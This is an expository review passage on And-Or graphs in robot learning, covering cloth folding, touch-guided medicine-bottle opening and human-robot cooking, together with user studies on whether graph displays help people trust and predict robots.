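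In an invented example, folding one sleeve and then the other has a P(state) of 0.65, and people describe it as a unit ("fold the two sleeves") 80% of the time. Folding the second sleeve and then the hem has a P(state) of 0.75, but people describe it as a unit only 20% of the time. The second pair scores higher on P(state) alone, but when language is averaged in, the first pair ranks first by 0.725 to 0.475, and the graph gets a node that matches how people think about the task. If the program finds several routes between the same two states, such as left sleeve first or right sleeve first, it makes them branches of an Or-node and sets their probabilities from how often each occurs.

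Liu and colleagues tested the graph by using it to label new videos. In each of five rounds, the program learned from 36 demonstrations and labelled the other nine. The table below shows the results for complex actions, which consist of several simpler ones. It lists the F-score and the two measures it combines, precision (the share of the program's labels that were correct) and recall (the share of the correct labels that the program found).

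| | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language not used to choose nodes | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Language used to choose nodes | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Language mainly helped the program find more of the actions. It didn't change how the program labelled single folds, because it affected only the nodes above them.

The scores also depended on how the program handled vision errors. The researchers counted 18 distinct states of the shirt in the videos, but the clustering produced more than 30 on average. When the program accepted only the best match for each observed state, the F-score was 0.18, even with language. It rose to 0.75 when the program considered the 20 best matches and used the graph to choose a plausible combination. This corrected much of the noise, but it could also cause an unusual fold to be labeled as a familiar one. There were only six demonstrators, so the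 test videos probably showed people who also appeared in the training videos. Liu and colleagues didn't have a robot fold anything with the learned graph, which they left as a basis for future planning and execution.

### From virtual reality to a real robot

In *Graph-based Hierarchical Knowledge Representation for Robot Task Transfer from Virtual to Physical* (2020), Zhang, Zhu and Zhu used demonstrations in virtual reality to teach a physical robot to fold clothes. People wearing headsets folded virtual clothes with hand controllers, and a two-armed Baxter robot then folded real ones. The researchers built six virtual scenes, with three levels of realism in the physics and two in the interaction, and recorded 30 demonstrations in each.

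The system learns what to do, which it stores in an And-Or graph, and, at a lower level, how to make each fold. To learn a fold, it estimates where people tend to grip and release the cloth, then averages their hand movements, giving more weight to typical ones. To use a movement in the real world, it multiplies the path by the ratio of the real distance to the virtual distance. If a sleeve fold covers 20 centimetres in the simulation and 30 on the table, it scales the path by 1.5.

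Zhang and colleagues describe the gap between the real and virtual worlds with relative entropy. The formula is the same as Fire's score for causal links, with real probabilities replacing the observed shares and virtual probabilities replacing the predicted shares. Suppose a real sleeve springs back after 20% of folds and the virtual sleeve after only 5%. The relative entropy is then 0.14. A better simulation, in which the sleeve springs back after 15% of folds, lowers it to 0.009. The derivation assumes that both worlds share the same parse graphs, so the whole gap lies in how the steps look and behave.

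The robot completed the task using the knowledge from all six scenes. Fourteen graduate students then ranked the results by how well the clothes were folded. More realistic interaction gave better folds at every level of physical realism. More realistic physics improved the folds when the interaction was also realistic (p < 0.001), but made no detectable difference otherwise (p = 0.751).

In the three scenes with simple interaction, the system learned at most where to grip the cloth. In the three with realistic interaction, it also had a path for the hand, which was a preset line, an estimated line or the demonstrator's full movement. The motion data may therefore have contributed more to the better folds than the graph did. Every version of the robot used a graph, so the experiment can't show whether a system without one would have done worse.

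The researchers also tested the learned knowledge on trousers, shorts and a dress. They checked the sequence of actions and whether the garment covered less area after each step. Area is a weak measure of folding, because a dress rolled into a ball would also cover less area. The pictures of these folds mark the positions of "virtual fingers", which suggests that at least part of this test was simulated.

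### What an inspector can read from the graph

If a folding robot leaves the right sleeve sticking out, an inspector can check whether the graph has a node for that sleeve, whether the chosen plan includes folding it, and whether the causal graph requires both sleeves to be in before the body is folded. If one of these is missing, the inspector has found a fault and knows where to correct it. If they are all present, the fault is in something the graph doesn't show.

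| Question | Where the answer is |
|---|---|
| Which parts of the garment does the robot distinguish? | spatial graph |
| Which orders of folding does it allow, and how common was each? | temporal graph and its probabilities |
| What must be true before a fold can have its effect? | causal graph |
| Did the robot find the end of the sleeve in this frame? | contour and keypoint program |
| Why did it decide that an action caused a change? | force model and the threshold for lining up |
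| Where does it grip, and what path does the arm take? | folding algorithm or learned hand movements |
| Did the gripper hold on? | motor control software and sensor readings |

The first three rows cover most of what a person would want to know about the plan, and the others cover much of what goes wrong with cloth. A programmer can read hand-written perception and motion code, but that takes different skills from reading a diagram. Zhang and colleagues relied on ready-made packages for the details of control, and they say these packages may have affected how well the knowledge transferred.

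A learned graph can also be hard to read. Only 33% of the nodes above the single folds acquired a label when Liu and colleagues used language to choose nodes, and only 18% did without it. The unlabelled nodes are changes between numbered states, which a reader would have to interpret from the videos. The same arrangement of the shirt can also appear under several numbers, because there are more than 30 clusters for 18 real states.

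The labels can also mislead. One of the learned graphs has two separate nodes labeled "fold the t-shirt", for actions that start or end with the shirt in different states. Someone who reads only the labels would take them for the same action.

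## A robot that opens medicine bottles

The folding robots learned from camera footage, but that isn't enough for a childproof medicine bottle, because pushing the cap down while twisting it looks much like only twisting it. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) therefore gave a Baxter robot a temporal And-Or graph for the order of the steps and a neural network for the sense of touch. They tested the robot with the graph alone, with the network alone and with both, and studied what people learned from watching the graph.

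### Recording forces with a glove

The researchers recorded people opening three bottles while wearing a glove with 15 motion sensors that track the fingers and 26 force sensors on the palm and fingers. The force sensors contain a material whose electrical resistance changes under pressure.

| Bottle | How it opens | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | twist (no lock) | 29 |
| 2 | push down and twist | 23 |
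| 3 | pinch and twist | 12 |

The numbers differ because some bottles open in more ways than others. *Feeling the Force*, a 2017 paper by Edmonds, Gao and colleagues on an earlier version of the robot, reports about ten recorded trials for each technique. People can open the unlocked bottle by twisting, by pushing and twisting, or by pinching and twisting. They can push the second cap with the palm or the fingers, but they can open the third bottle in only one way. These differences affect the graph's probabilities, which come from how often each action occurs in the demonstrations.

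The researchers marked by hand where each action began and ended. They then treated each demonstration as a sentence whose words are actions, such as "approach, grasp, twist, pull".

### Learning the graph from the demonstrations

To turn the 64 sentences into an And-Or graph, the researchers used a method from Tu, Pavlovskaia and Zhu's *Unsupervised Structure Learning of Stochastic And-Or Grammars*. It looks for the graph with the highest posterior probability, meaning its probability in light of the demonstrations:

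p(G | X) ∝ p(G) × p(X | G) = (1/Z) × e^(−α‖G‖) × ∏ p(xᵢ | G)

Here *G* is a candidate graph, *X* is the set of demonstrations and *xᵢ* is one of them. ‖*G*‖ is the size of the graph, α sets how heavily the formula penalises size, and *Z* is a constant. The exponential term favours small graphs, and the product favours graphs that make the demonstrations probable. A graph that allowed any action at any time could be very small, but it would make each demonstration improbable.

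The search starts from a graph that lists every demonstration as a separate branch of one large Or-node. This graph fits the data as well as possible but is very large. The program then looks for fragments, each a new And-node with Or-nodes beneath it, that would make the graph smaller. It adds the fragment that raises the posterior most, rewrites the demonstrations to use it, and repeats until no fragment raises it further.

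Adding And-nodes and Or-nodes together works better than adding either kind alone. Tu, Pavlovskaia and Zhu found that adding an Or-node by itself usually lowers the posterior, even when the correct graph contains that node, so a program that took one small step at a time would never add it. With few demonstrations, many valid combinations never appear in the data, and a program that added And-nodes by themselves would miss them.

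In an invented example, three people demonstrate "push, twist, pull", "push, twist, let go" and "pinch, twist, pull". One graph lists all three sequences. A more compact graph has one And-node with three children, which are push or pinch, then twist, then pull or let go. Two of the three people pushed and two pulled, so push and pull each get a probability of 2/3. If size is the number of symbols on the right-hand side of the rules and α is 0.2, the two graphs compare as follows.

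| | List of demonstrations | Compact graph |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 12 | 7 |
| Size term, e^(−0.2 × size) | 0.091 | 0.247 |
| Probability of the three demonstrations | 0.037 | 0.022 |
| Product | 0.0034 | 0.0054 |

The compact graph wins, although it fits the data less well. If α were 0.1, the list would narrowly win.

The compact graph also gives a probability of 1/9 to "pinch, twist, let go", which nobody demonstrated. A learned graph can therefore give the robot new sequences, some useful and some possibly wrong. The terminal nodes have names because people labelled the actions, but the search doesn't name the And-nodes and Or-nodes it creates. A reader has to work out what each one represents from the actions below it.

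### Choosing the next action from the graph

Once the robot has carried out some actions, the graph can predict the next one. The calculation uses prefix probabilities. The prefix probability of a partial sequence is the total probability of all the complete sequences that begin with it. Dividing one prefix probability by another gives the probability of the next action:

p(next action | actions so far, G) = p(actions so far + next action … | G) / p(actions so far … | G)

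Suppose a graph allows three sequences.

| Sequence | Probability |
|---|---|
| grasp, push, twist, pull | 0.5 |
| grasp, push, twist, push, twist, pull | 0.1 |
| grasp, pinch, twist, pull | 0.4 |

The first two begin with "grasp, push, twist", so that prefix has a probability of 0.6. After it, the next action is pull with a probability of 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83, or push with a probability of 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.17. After "grasp, pinch, twist", the next action is certain to be pull. The robot has just twisted the cap in both cases, so a program that used only the latest action couldn't distinguish between them.

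When the robot used only the graph, Edmonds and colleagues had it choose actions at random according to the graph's probabilities. If it always took the most probable action, it would try the same sequence on every bottle, and if push were more probable than pinch, it would never open a cap that requires pinching. Choosing at random varies the sequence, but the choices still don't depend on what the gripper senses.

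### What the touch network predicts

The neural network predicts which action a human demonstrator would take next, given the forces on the robot's gripper. A person's hand and a gripper produce very different readings, so the network has to translate between them. It has three parts:

- An autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct it, reduces 80 measurements from the glove (26 forces and 54 numbers for the pose of the hand) to eight numbers.
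- A second part converts four measurements from the robot (the gripper's position and three forces) into the eight numbers that a human hand would have produced at the same point in the task.
- A third part takes the eight numbers and the current action, and gives a probability for each possible next action.

To train the second part, the researchers had the robot carry out actions under supervision and kept the readings from those that succeeded. They paired these readings with human demonstrations of the same actions. The third part learned from the labelled demonstrations which action came next.

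The network responds to the bottle in the gripper, but it has almost no memory because it receives only the latest action and the current forces.

It is also much harder to read than the graph. In the 2017 paper, Edmonds and colleagues call the eight numbers "fluents", but they are not named properties such as "cap locked" or "cap unlocked". An inspector can't look up whether the robot treats the cap as unlocked, and the system has no separate causal graph with a rule that the cap must be unlocked before it comes off.

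### Combining the graph with touch

Parsers normally work on definite symbols, such as the words of a sentence. The Earley parser, a standard algorithm from 1970, reads one symbol at a time and tracks every grammar rule that could still apply. A sensor instead provides a set of action probabilities for each moment. If only the most probable action at each moment is passed to the parser, a single wrong label can produce a sequence that the grammar doesn't allow, and the parser will reject it.

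*Generalized Earley Parser* (Qi, Jia and Zhu, 2018) solved this problem for video by searching only through sequences that the grammar allows and scoring each one with the classifier's probabilities. That version used the grammar only to determine which sequences were possible. *A Generalized Earley Parser for Human Activity Parsing and Prediction* (Qi, Jia and colleagues) added the grammar's probabilities to the score.

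The search works on a tree of prefixes. If *l* is a sequence that ends in action *k*, and *l⁻* is the same sequence without *k*, then the score of *l* as an account of the readings up to time *t* is:

p(l, t) = yₜ(k) × [p(l, t−1) + p(k | l⁻, G) × p(l⁻, t−1)]

Here yₜ(*k*) is the probability that the classifier gives to action *k* at time *t*. The two terms in the brackets cover the two possibilities, that *k* was already under way or that it has just begun. If it has just begun, the graph's probability for that step also counts. The score of *l* as a prefix, with anything allowed afterwards, adds up all the times at which *k* could have begun:

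prefix(l) = Σₜ yₜ(k) × p(k | l⁻, G) × p(l⁻, t−1)

These scores leave out a normalising constant, so only their relative sizes matter.

### Push or pinch?

Edmonds and colleagues illustrate the method with a small graph in which the robot grasps the cap, either pushes it (probability 0.6) or pinches it (0.4), then twists it and pulls it off. On the graph alone, pushing is more likely than pinching. The touch network supplies six readings, each giving a probability of 0.6 to one action and 0.1 to each of the other four.

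| Reading | Grasp | Push | Pinch | Twist | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Every sequence starts with grasp. The scores for "grasp" as an account of the first one, two, three, four and five readings are 0.6, 0.36, 0.036, 0.0036 and 0.00036. The next action can begin at any reading from the second to the sixth, so the prefix scores are:

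prefix(grasp, push) = 0.6 × 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.36 + 0.036 + 0.0036 + 0.00036) = 0.060

prefix(grasp, pinch) = 0.4 × (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.036 + 0.1 × 0.0036 + 0.1 × 0.00036) = 0.119

The graph favours push by 1.5 to 1, but the touch readings favour pinch by about 3 to 1, so pinch's combined score is about twice that of push.

The program always extends the prefix with the highest score. "Stop" in the table below means the sequence ends there and accounts for all six readings.

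| Step | Prefix extended | New candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | grasp (0.600) | push 0.060, pinch 0.119, stop 0.00004 |
| 2 | grasp, pinch (0.119) | twist 0.058, stop 0.0007 |
| 3 | grasp, push (0.060) | twist 0.009, stop 0.00009 |
| 4 | grasp, pinch, twist (0.058) | pull 0.006, stop 0.033 |

At step 3, the program returns to push, because 0.060 is slightly higher than 0.058. After step 4, the best remaining candidate is stopping after "grasp, pinch, twist", with a score of 0.033. No sequence can score higher than its beginning, so no unexplored sequence can do better, and the search ends.

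The caption in Edmonds and colleagues' paper gives the answer as "grasp, pinch, pull", but this must be a mistake, since the example graph requires a twist before the pull. The table of scores, reprinted in Edmonds's doctoral dissertation, *Learning How and Why* (2021), lists the 0.033 for "grasp, pinch, twist".

Readings can override the graph's probabilities but not its structure. With these readings, the search would return "grasp, push, twist" only if the graph gave push a probability of at least about 0.94. No reading could make the robot twist straight after grasping, because the graph contains no such sequence. The network's output function, by contrast, always gives every action at least a tiny probability.

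A program that analyzes a video can only estimate which actions have already happened, but a robot has a record of the actions it chose. The researchers' only change for the robot was to set the probability of each chosen action to 1 and the others to 0, which removes every sequence that doesn't match the robot's history. Because the graph records attempts, it still counts a push as done if the gripper slips. Only the touch readings can reveal the problem.

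### Results on five bottles

The researchers tested the robot on the three bottles from the demonstrations and on two new ones, one without a lock and one with a push-and-twist lock. The new bottles differed in size and shape and produced different forces. Each version of the robot made 155 attempts, 31 on each bottle. The success rates for each bottle appear only in bar charts, but the combined version did best on all five. Chi-squared tests, which estimate how easily chance could produce a difference between success rates, gave these results over all the bottles.

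| Comparison | χ² | p |
|---|---|---|
| Combined system and graph alone | 10.09 | 0.0015 |
| Combined system and network alone | 13.01 | below 0.001 |
| Graph alone and network alone | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Despite the result in the last row, the graph and the network were not interchangeable. The graph did slightly better on the bottle without a lock, but the network did better on the pinch-and-twist bottle because the robot needed to feel when to pinch. The graph's success rate also fell faster as the locks became more complex, and Edmonds and colleagues describe the graph as brittle when a task requires touch.

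The pattern reversed on the new bottles. The graph did about as well as on the equivalent familiar bottles, since a push-and-twist cap needs the same steps whatever its size. The network did significantly worse because the forces no longer resembled those in its training data. With both together, the robot could follow the graph's steps when the forces were unfamiliar, and use the forces to choose when several steps were possible. The researchers also fitted bottles with 3D-printed caps that changed the forces again, and report that the combined system still performed well.

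These results are good evidence that the robot benefits from both touch and a memory of its earlier actions, but weaker evidence that the memory has to be a graph. The graph-only robot had no sense of touch, and the network-only robot remembered just one action, so each lacked something the task requires. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, could have combined touch data with a longer memory. In the 2017 paper, Edmonds and colleagues argue that such networks typically capture only a few steps of history, but they didn't test one on the bottles.

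### Tracing a failure to the graph

The 2017 experiments used an earlier touch network and a different set of five bottles, with roughly 20 attempts per bottle for each version. Unlike the later paper, *Feeling the Force* gives the individual success rates. The table below counts every attempt that opened the bottle as a success, even if the robot took unnecessary steps.

| Bottle in the 2017 tests | Graph alone | Network alone | Combined |
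|---|---|---|---|
| No lock, demonstrated | 65% | 22% | 78% |
| Push and twist, demonstrated | 39% | 35% | 83% |
| Pinch and twist, demonstrated | 11% | 12% | 35% |
| Push and twist, new | 57% | 43% | 93% |
| Push and twist at least twice, new | 30% | 17% | 61% |

The researchers also sorted the failures by cause, and nearly all of the combined system's came from a wrong sequence of actions. Poor execution, such as a failed grasp, caused failure in only 4% of attempts on one bottle and in none on the others. Most of the failures were therefore in the plan, where a graph is most useful to an inspector. In cloth folding, by contrast, much of what goes wrong lies outside the graph.

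With the pinch-and-twist bottle, for example, the network has no force data until the gripper touches the cap, so the graph determines the first action after the approach. The robot pinched first only about 15% of the time, because few of the demonstrations involved pinching. When it did pinch first, it opened the bottle every time. A reader of the graph could have found the low probability on the pinch branch and traced it to the choice of demonstrations. Edmonds and colleagues suggest including the type of bottle in the graph, so that the probabilities could differ between locks.

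Failures later in a sequence are harder to trace. An inspector can still separate the graph's influence from that of the touch readings and identify which one led the robot to choose a wrong action. In the worked example, the graph contributed 0.6 and 0.4, and the touch readings contributed about 0.1 and 0.3. But if the network was responsible, the inspector would find only eight unnamed numbers and the weights that produced them.

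### Actions the robot could not learn

The robot learned the order of its actions from people, but the researchers designed the individual actions. Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Supplementary Materials for A tale of two explanations* that they assumed every human action had an equivalent the robot could carry out. They matched the two sets by hand, so when the next action in the graph is "twist", the robot runs a movement that a person chose for that word.

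The graph can produce new sequences of these actions, but not new actions. If a cap opened only when two arrows lined up, and "line up the arrows" wasn't on the list, no number of push-and-twist demonstrations would add it.

The actions also have no adjustable settings, such as how far to twist. A person may have to twist a cap twice because a wrist turns only so far, while some grippers could open it in one longer turn. The graph copies the two human twists, and the robot can't replace them with a single larger one. The researchers give this as a reason why results varied among the push-and-twist bottles in 2017. One of those bottles needed at least two rounds of pushing and twisting, while the others needed only one.

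## What people learned from watching the robot's graph

An engineer can trace some of the bottle robot's failures to its graph, but most people who work near a robot will see only what it displays while it runs. Edmonds and colleagues therefore showed the graph to students and tested whether seeing it made them trust the robot more and helped them predict its next action.

### Five groups and one set of videos

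The researchers recruited 163 psychology students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and assigned them at random to five groups. Every student watched the robot open a medicine bottle in one video and fail to open the same bottle in another. The groups differed only in what appeared alongside the videos:

- nothing
- the graph, which showed the robot's plan in real time as it chose each action
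- a touch display, in which the palm of the gripper turned from green to red as the force on it increased
- the graph and the touch display together
- a short text at the end, which the researchers had written, about why the robot had succeeded or failed

The students then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted or believed that the robot could open a medicine bottle. Next, they watched a new video of the robot successfully opening the same bottle, with no display for any group. After each of the robot's actions, they chose what it would do next from eight options: push, pinch, pull, twist, grasp, let go, move the left arm into position, or nothing. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.125.

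The researchers excluded 13 students who failed a test on reading the touch display, which left 30 in each group. If only the two groups that saw this display took the test, the exclusions may have made those groups more attentive than the others.

| Display | Mean trust (standard deviation) | Mean prediction accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 (16.8) | 0.481 (0.176) |
| Graph | 81.9 (17.4) | 0.641 (0.228) |
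| Touch | 75.7 (16.2) | 0.541 (0.231) |
| Graph and touch | 82.6 (17.5) | 0.644 (0.202) |
| Text | 70.1 (22.7) | 0.593 (0.218) |

Even the students who saw no display predicted almost half of the actions after watching the robot only twice. The type of display affected both trust (p = 0.026) and prediction (p = 0.017) in the overall tests. The next table gives the p-values for pairs of groups, except the four pairs that didn't differ significantly on either measure.

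| Comparison | Trust | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Graph and touch vs none | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| Graph vs none | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Graph and touch vs text | 0.022 | not significant |
| Graph vs text | 0.030 | not significant |
| Text vs none | not significant | 0.036 |
| Touch vs none | not significant | not significant |

Edmonds and colleagues used a threshold of 0.05 for every pair. With ten pairs per measure, the Bonferroni correction, a strict safeguard against chance findings, would lower the threshold to 0.005. Only two results would remain significant. They show that students who saw the graph, with or without the touch display, predicted the robot's behaviour better than students who saw no display. The evidence that the graph helped students predict the robot's behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence that it raised their trust, although the paper's title emphasises trust.

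The graph raised trust more than the text did, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in prediction accuracy. This doesn't show that the displays were equally useful, because the standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.16 for the graph's advantage in accuracy. The graph could have been much better than the text or slightly worse.

Edmonds and colleagues conclude that a good explanation names the robot's steps and appears as the robot acts. The text explanation named some of the steps, but it was less detailed than the graph and appeared only at the end, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Showing information at the right time and place doesn't always help people predict what a robot will do. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, gave 30 people the same information about a walking robot's position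 and planned path, either through augmented-reality glasses or on a phone. The glasses made people more aware of where the robot was than the phone did, but no better at anticipating its actions.

### Trust and the hardest bottle

On the pinch-and-twist bottle, the touch network alone had outperformed the graph alone. Yet students who saw only the touch display didn't trust the robot significantly more than those who saw no display. Adding the touch display to the graph raised mean trust by just 0.7 points. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the parts of a robot that earn people's trust may differ from those that make it succeed. They suggest that the force readings were too detailed and gave little impression that the robot was acting rationally.

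This is a useful warning for anyone who designs a robot's display, but the evidence for it is indirect. Unlike the touch display, the graph did better than no display, but the graph and touch groups didn't differ significantly on trust or prediction.

The graph display also showed which actions the robot was planning, while the touch display showed only the forces that went into the neural network, not the action the network predicted. The experiment therefore did not directly compare a graph with a neural network. A panel with the network's probabilities for "push", "pinch" and "twist" might have helped as much as the graph.

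The prediction test may also have favoured the graph because the answers were action names, which the graph displayed. A push on the cap is hard to see on video, so students without the names had less chance to learn the sequence. The text could supply some of the same information. In one example, the key actions were listed as pushing the cap three times and twisting it three times.

### Raised trust and warranted trust

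*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in an AI system as the belief that it will keep to a particular contract, such as opening the bottle. Trust is warranted if it comes from the system's actual ability to keep that contract. One way to check this is to change the ability and see whether people's trust changes too.

Suppose we try two displays on a good robot and a bad one, with these invented results:

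| Robot | Trust with no display | Trust with display A | Trust with display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens 90% of bottles | 70 | 80 | 85 |
| Opens 30% of bottles | 60 | 70 | 35 |

Display A raises people's trust by ten points whether the robot is good or bad. Display B helps people tell the good robot from the bad one, even though it lowers their trust in the bad one. An experiment with only the good robot would make both displays look like improvements.

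Edmonds and colleagues showed every group the same videos, so the extra ten points of trust in the graph group can't reflect better performance by the robot. The students without a display might have trusted the robot too little, in which case the graph made trust more accurate, but the researchers didn't compare the ratings with the robot's real success rate. They also didn't test whether a plausible but false graph would raise trust just as much.

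The researchers treated prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust because people trust a machine more when they can predict it. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish trust from predictability, since people can trust a system whose behaviour they can't anticipate. Correct predictions can also give people good reason to distrust a robot, for example when a student foresees that it will twist a childproof cap without pushing it.

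How well people predict the robot's actions is a closer measure of interpretability than how much they trust it, but the students had to predict only what the robot did, not why, in one successful attempt to open a bottle they had already seen. Nobody had to find a fault in the graph or explain the failed attempt. The participants were young students (mean age 20.7) and the task had only eight possible answers, so the results may not apply to a technician inspecting a much larger graph.

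Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared planners of different ability in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*. Thirty people judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. A classical planner was always right, while half of the plans from a language model were wrong. After people learned whether each plan was correct, their mean trust was 6.27 out of 7 for the classical planner and 3.85 for the language model. Explaining why plans were right or wrong had no significant effect on trust.

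The explanations helped people judge the plans, raising the average from 1.52 to 1.76 correct out of 2. But each explanation stated whether the plan worked, while people in the comparison condition had to decide before they learned this, so the improvement may have come from being told the answer. When people could instead ask the model to revise a plan, their trust rose to 4.45 and their accuracy fell to 1.38. Neither change was statistically significant, but Chen and colleagues suggest that being able to request revisions may make people trust a plan too much.

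### Working out why a robot failed

LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, asked people to diagnose failures. Their robot used a behaviour tree to fetch a screw and put it in a caddy. The researchers emptied the screw bin, moved it while the robot was looking for a screw, or put the caddy out of reach. Each of the 186 online participants watched three videos and chose the cause of each failure from a list. They didn't see the tree, but heard the robot give one of three kinds of explanation:

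- The robot said only that it couldn't complete its task.
- It named the step that had failed, for example that it couldn't pick up a screw because it couldn't detect one.
- It named an assumption that no longer held, for which the researchers had added special checks to the tree.

| | Task failed | Failed step | Broken assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cause: bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
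| Correct cause: bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Correct cause: caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| Mean trust (out of 7) | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |

Naming the failed step raised trust significantly, though it did little to help people diagnose the failure when the bin moved or the caddy was out of reach. When the bin was empty, it led 52% of people to conclude wrongly that the bin contained screws the robot couldn't detect. The robot had correctly reported which node failed, but the node's name suggested the wrong cause.

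The same distinction applies to And-Or graphs. A graph with only a sequence of actions, like the bottle robot's, can support an explanation such as "I could not pull off the cap". To say "the cap is still locked", the robot also needs fluents and preconditions, and a way to check them. LeMasurier and colleagues wrote their checks by hand, so the robot could explain only the kinds of failure they had anticipated.

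Preconditions also mattered in Gauthier, Morin and Paull's (2026) *PerceptTwin*, in which 93 people watched either a video of the scene or a simulated run of a robot's plan and predicted whether the plan would work. In one plan, a one-armed robot picked up a mug first and then had no free hand to open the fridge. The simulation improved predictions by up to 18% for failures of this kind, where it could display an error message. The simulation made no significant difference when every step ran but the result might still be wrong.

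Seeing the main steps of a plan may not be enough to make a robot feel understandable. In Schroder, Cheng and colleagues' (2026) *SHRIMP*, 35 people used a language model to plan kitchen tasks for a two-armed robot. A list of the main steps didn't significantly raise their ratings of the system's transparency compared with no plan. The ratings did rise, from 4.34 to 4.77, when people could also open each step, play it in simulation and edit it. This full version didn't significantly improve task success, and people found it more demanding than the list.

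### A graph of what a neural network does

*Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest recent equivalent to asking people to find faults in a graph. After robots controlled by neural networks have attempted a task many times, a program groups similar stretches of the network's internal activity into behaviours, and a vision-language model captions each one. The program then draws a graph that shows how often each behaviour led to another and how often attempts that included that behaviour succeeded. For example, if 20 attempts included "grasp the bowl" and 5 of them succeeded, that node would have a success rate of 25%. Clicking on a node plays the matching videos.

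Eighteen people examined 60 attempts at each of three tasks and chose the new demonstrations they thought would improve the robot most. The researchers had retrained the network with 30 extra demonstrations for each option, so they could score every choice by how far it fell short of the best one. For the first two tasks, each person used the graph once and an ordinary video browser once.

With the graph, people reported 37.6% less effort and 40.3% less time pressure, and 16 of the 18 chose it for their third task. But their decisions were no better. The shortfall from the best choice differed by 0.9 percentage points between the two displays (95% interval −6.1 to 8.5), and people were about equally confident with both. The cooking task was a poor test of decision quality because none of its options improved the robot significantly.

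This graph is a description drawn afterwards, like the parse graph of the second tea-making robot. It has no And-nodes or Or-nodes, and the robot doesn't use it to choose actions. People can therefore get at least some of the convenience of a readable graph from a robot controlled by a neural network.

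## A cooking robot that compares its plan with its partner's

Gao and colleagues built a robot to cook with a human partner. It keeps one parse graph of its own plan and another of what its partner seems to be planning. It shows an explanation only when the two disagree, whereas the bottle robot's display showed its graph all the time.

The robot is a character in a video game inspired by Overcooked, in which players prepare and serve dishes together. The parse graphs for the robot's plan and its partner's come from the same STC-AOG, and each covers the whole team. A parse graph records each partner's current sub-task and action, and the fluents each partner believes to be true. Zhu's group has also used parse graphs to model what a user believes about an image.

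Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, point out that the shared structure lets the robot compare the two plans directly. The shared structure also means that the robot can only attribute to its partner plans that its own graph contains. If the partner served the salad in a mixing bowl and the graph had no such step, the robot would have to interpret the partner's movements as one of the steps it knows.

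### Dividing the work

The robot first works out who should do what. It looks for the division of sub-tasks that minimises the time taken by the slower partner:

minimise, over *x* and *τ*, the larger of Σₛ xₛᵛ δₛᵛ for *v* = robot and *v* = human

Here xₛᵛ is 1 if partner *v* does sub-task *s* and 0 otherwise, δₛᵛ is how long *v* would need for it, and *τ* stands for the sub-tasks' finish times. A division is possible only if nobody holds two objects at once, each sub-task's preconditions are true when it starts, and the final state satisfies the goal.

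Suppose the team is making a salad from three lettuces and has already cut one. The times below are invented.

| Remaining sub-task | Robot | Person |
|---|---|---|
| prepare the second lettuce | 6 s | 12 s |
| prepare the third lettuce | 6 s | 12 s |
| get the plate | 12 s | 4 s |
| fill the plate and serve | 8 s | 5 s |

The best division gives both lettuces to the robot (12 seconds) and the plate and serving to the person (9 seconds), so the formula's value is 12. The salad will take 17 seconds, however, because the person can't serve it until the robot has finished cutting. As printed, the sum counts time spent working but not time spent waiting, which affects only the finishing times. This division is best by either measure, but in other kitchens the best plan could depend on which measure is used.

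To find the best plan, the program starts from the current state, tries every valid assignment, and uses the graph's transition rules to simulate the state each one leads to. The team can reach a state such as "second lettuce cut, plate on the counter" in more than one order, so the program keeps only the fastest route to each state. It then turns the best plan into a parse graph, with each sub-task broken down into actions.

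This approach assumes there is one best plan, which the person should follow. The review *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a planner that also uses an And-Or graph but represents the person's decisions as branches. A robot using this planner chooses its actions based on partial knowledge of what the person will do and what they prefer, so it has less need to correct them.

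### Acting or waiting

The robot gets its next action from a parse graph, but the kitchen may not be ready for that action. Before each action, the program checks the preconditions against the current state. The robot acts only if they are all true. Otherwise, it stands still and waits for its partner to do the missing part.

Suppose the robot's next action is to put lettuce on a plate, which must already be on the counter. If the person hasn't brought the plate, the robot waits. An inspector could find the unmet precondition in the graph, whereas someone who only watched the robot might think it had broken down.

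The robot also updates its plan as the work proceeds. It deletes finished nodes, reorders the others, and restores a deleted node if the team has to repeat a step. If the person does something unexpected, the robot plans again from the new state.

### Inferring the partner's plan

The robot infers its partner's plan from the partner's movements. For each sub-task the person might be doing, a path-planning program simulates a route through the kitchen. A second program measures how far the person's actual path departs from each simulated route, using dynamic time warping, which lines up two paths even if their speeds differ. In an example from Gao and colleagues' conference slides, a player's path is closer to the simulated route to a bowl than to the routes to the knife or the apples, so the robot infers that the player is going for the bowl.

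The program updates the probability of each plan at every time step:

P(plan at t + 1) = (1/Z) × e^(−diff/c) × λⁿ × P(plan at t)

"Diff" is the difference between the two paths, the constant *c* sets how much that difference counts, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The robot has already explained this plan to the person *n* times. The constant λ is greater than 1, so a plan becomes more likely once the robot has explained it.

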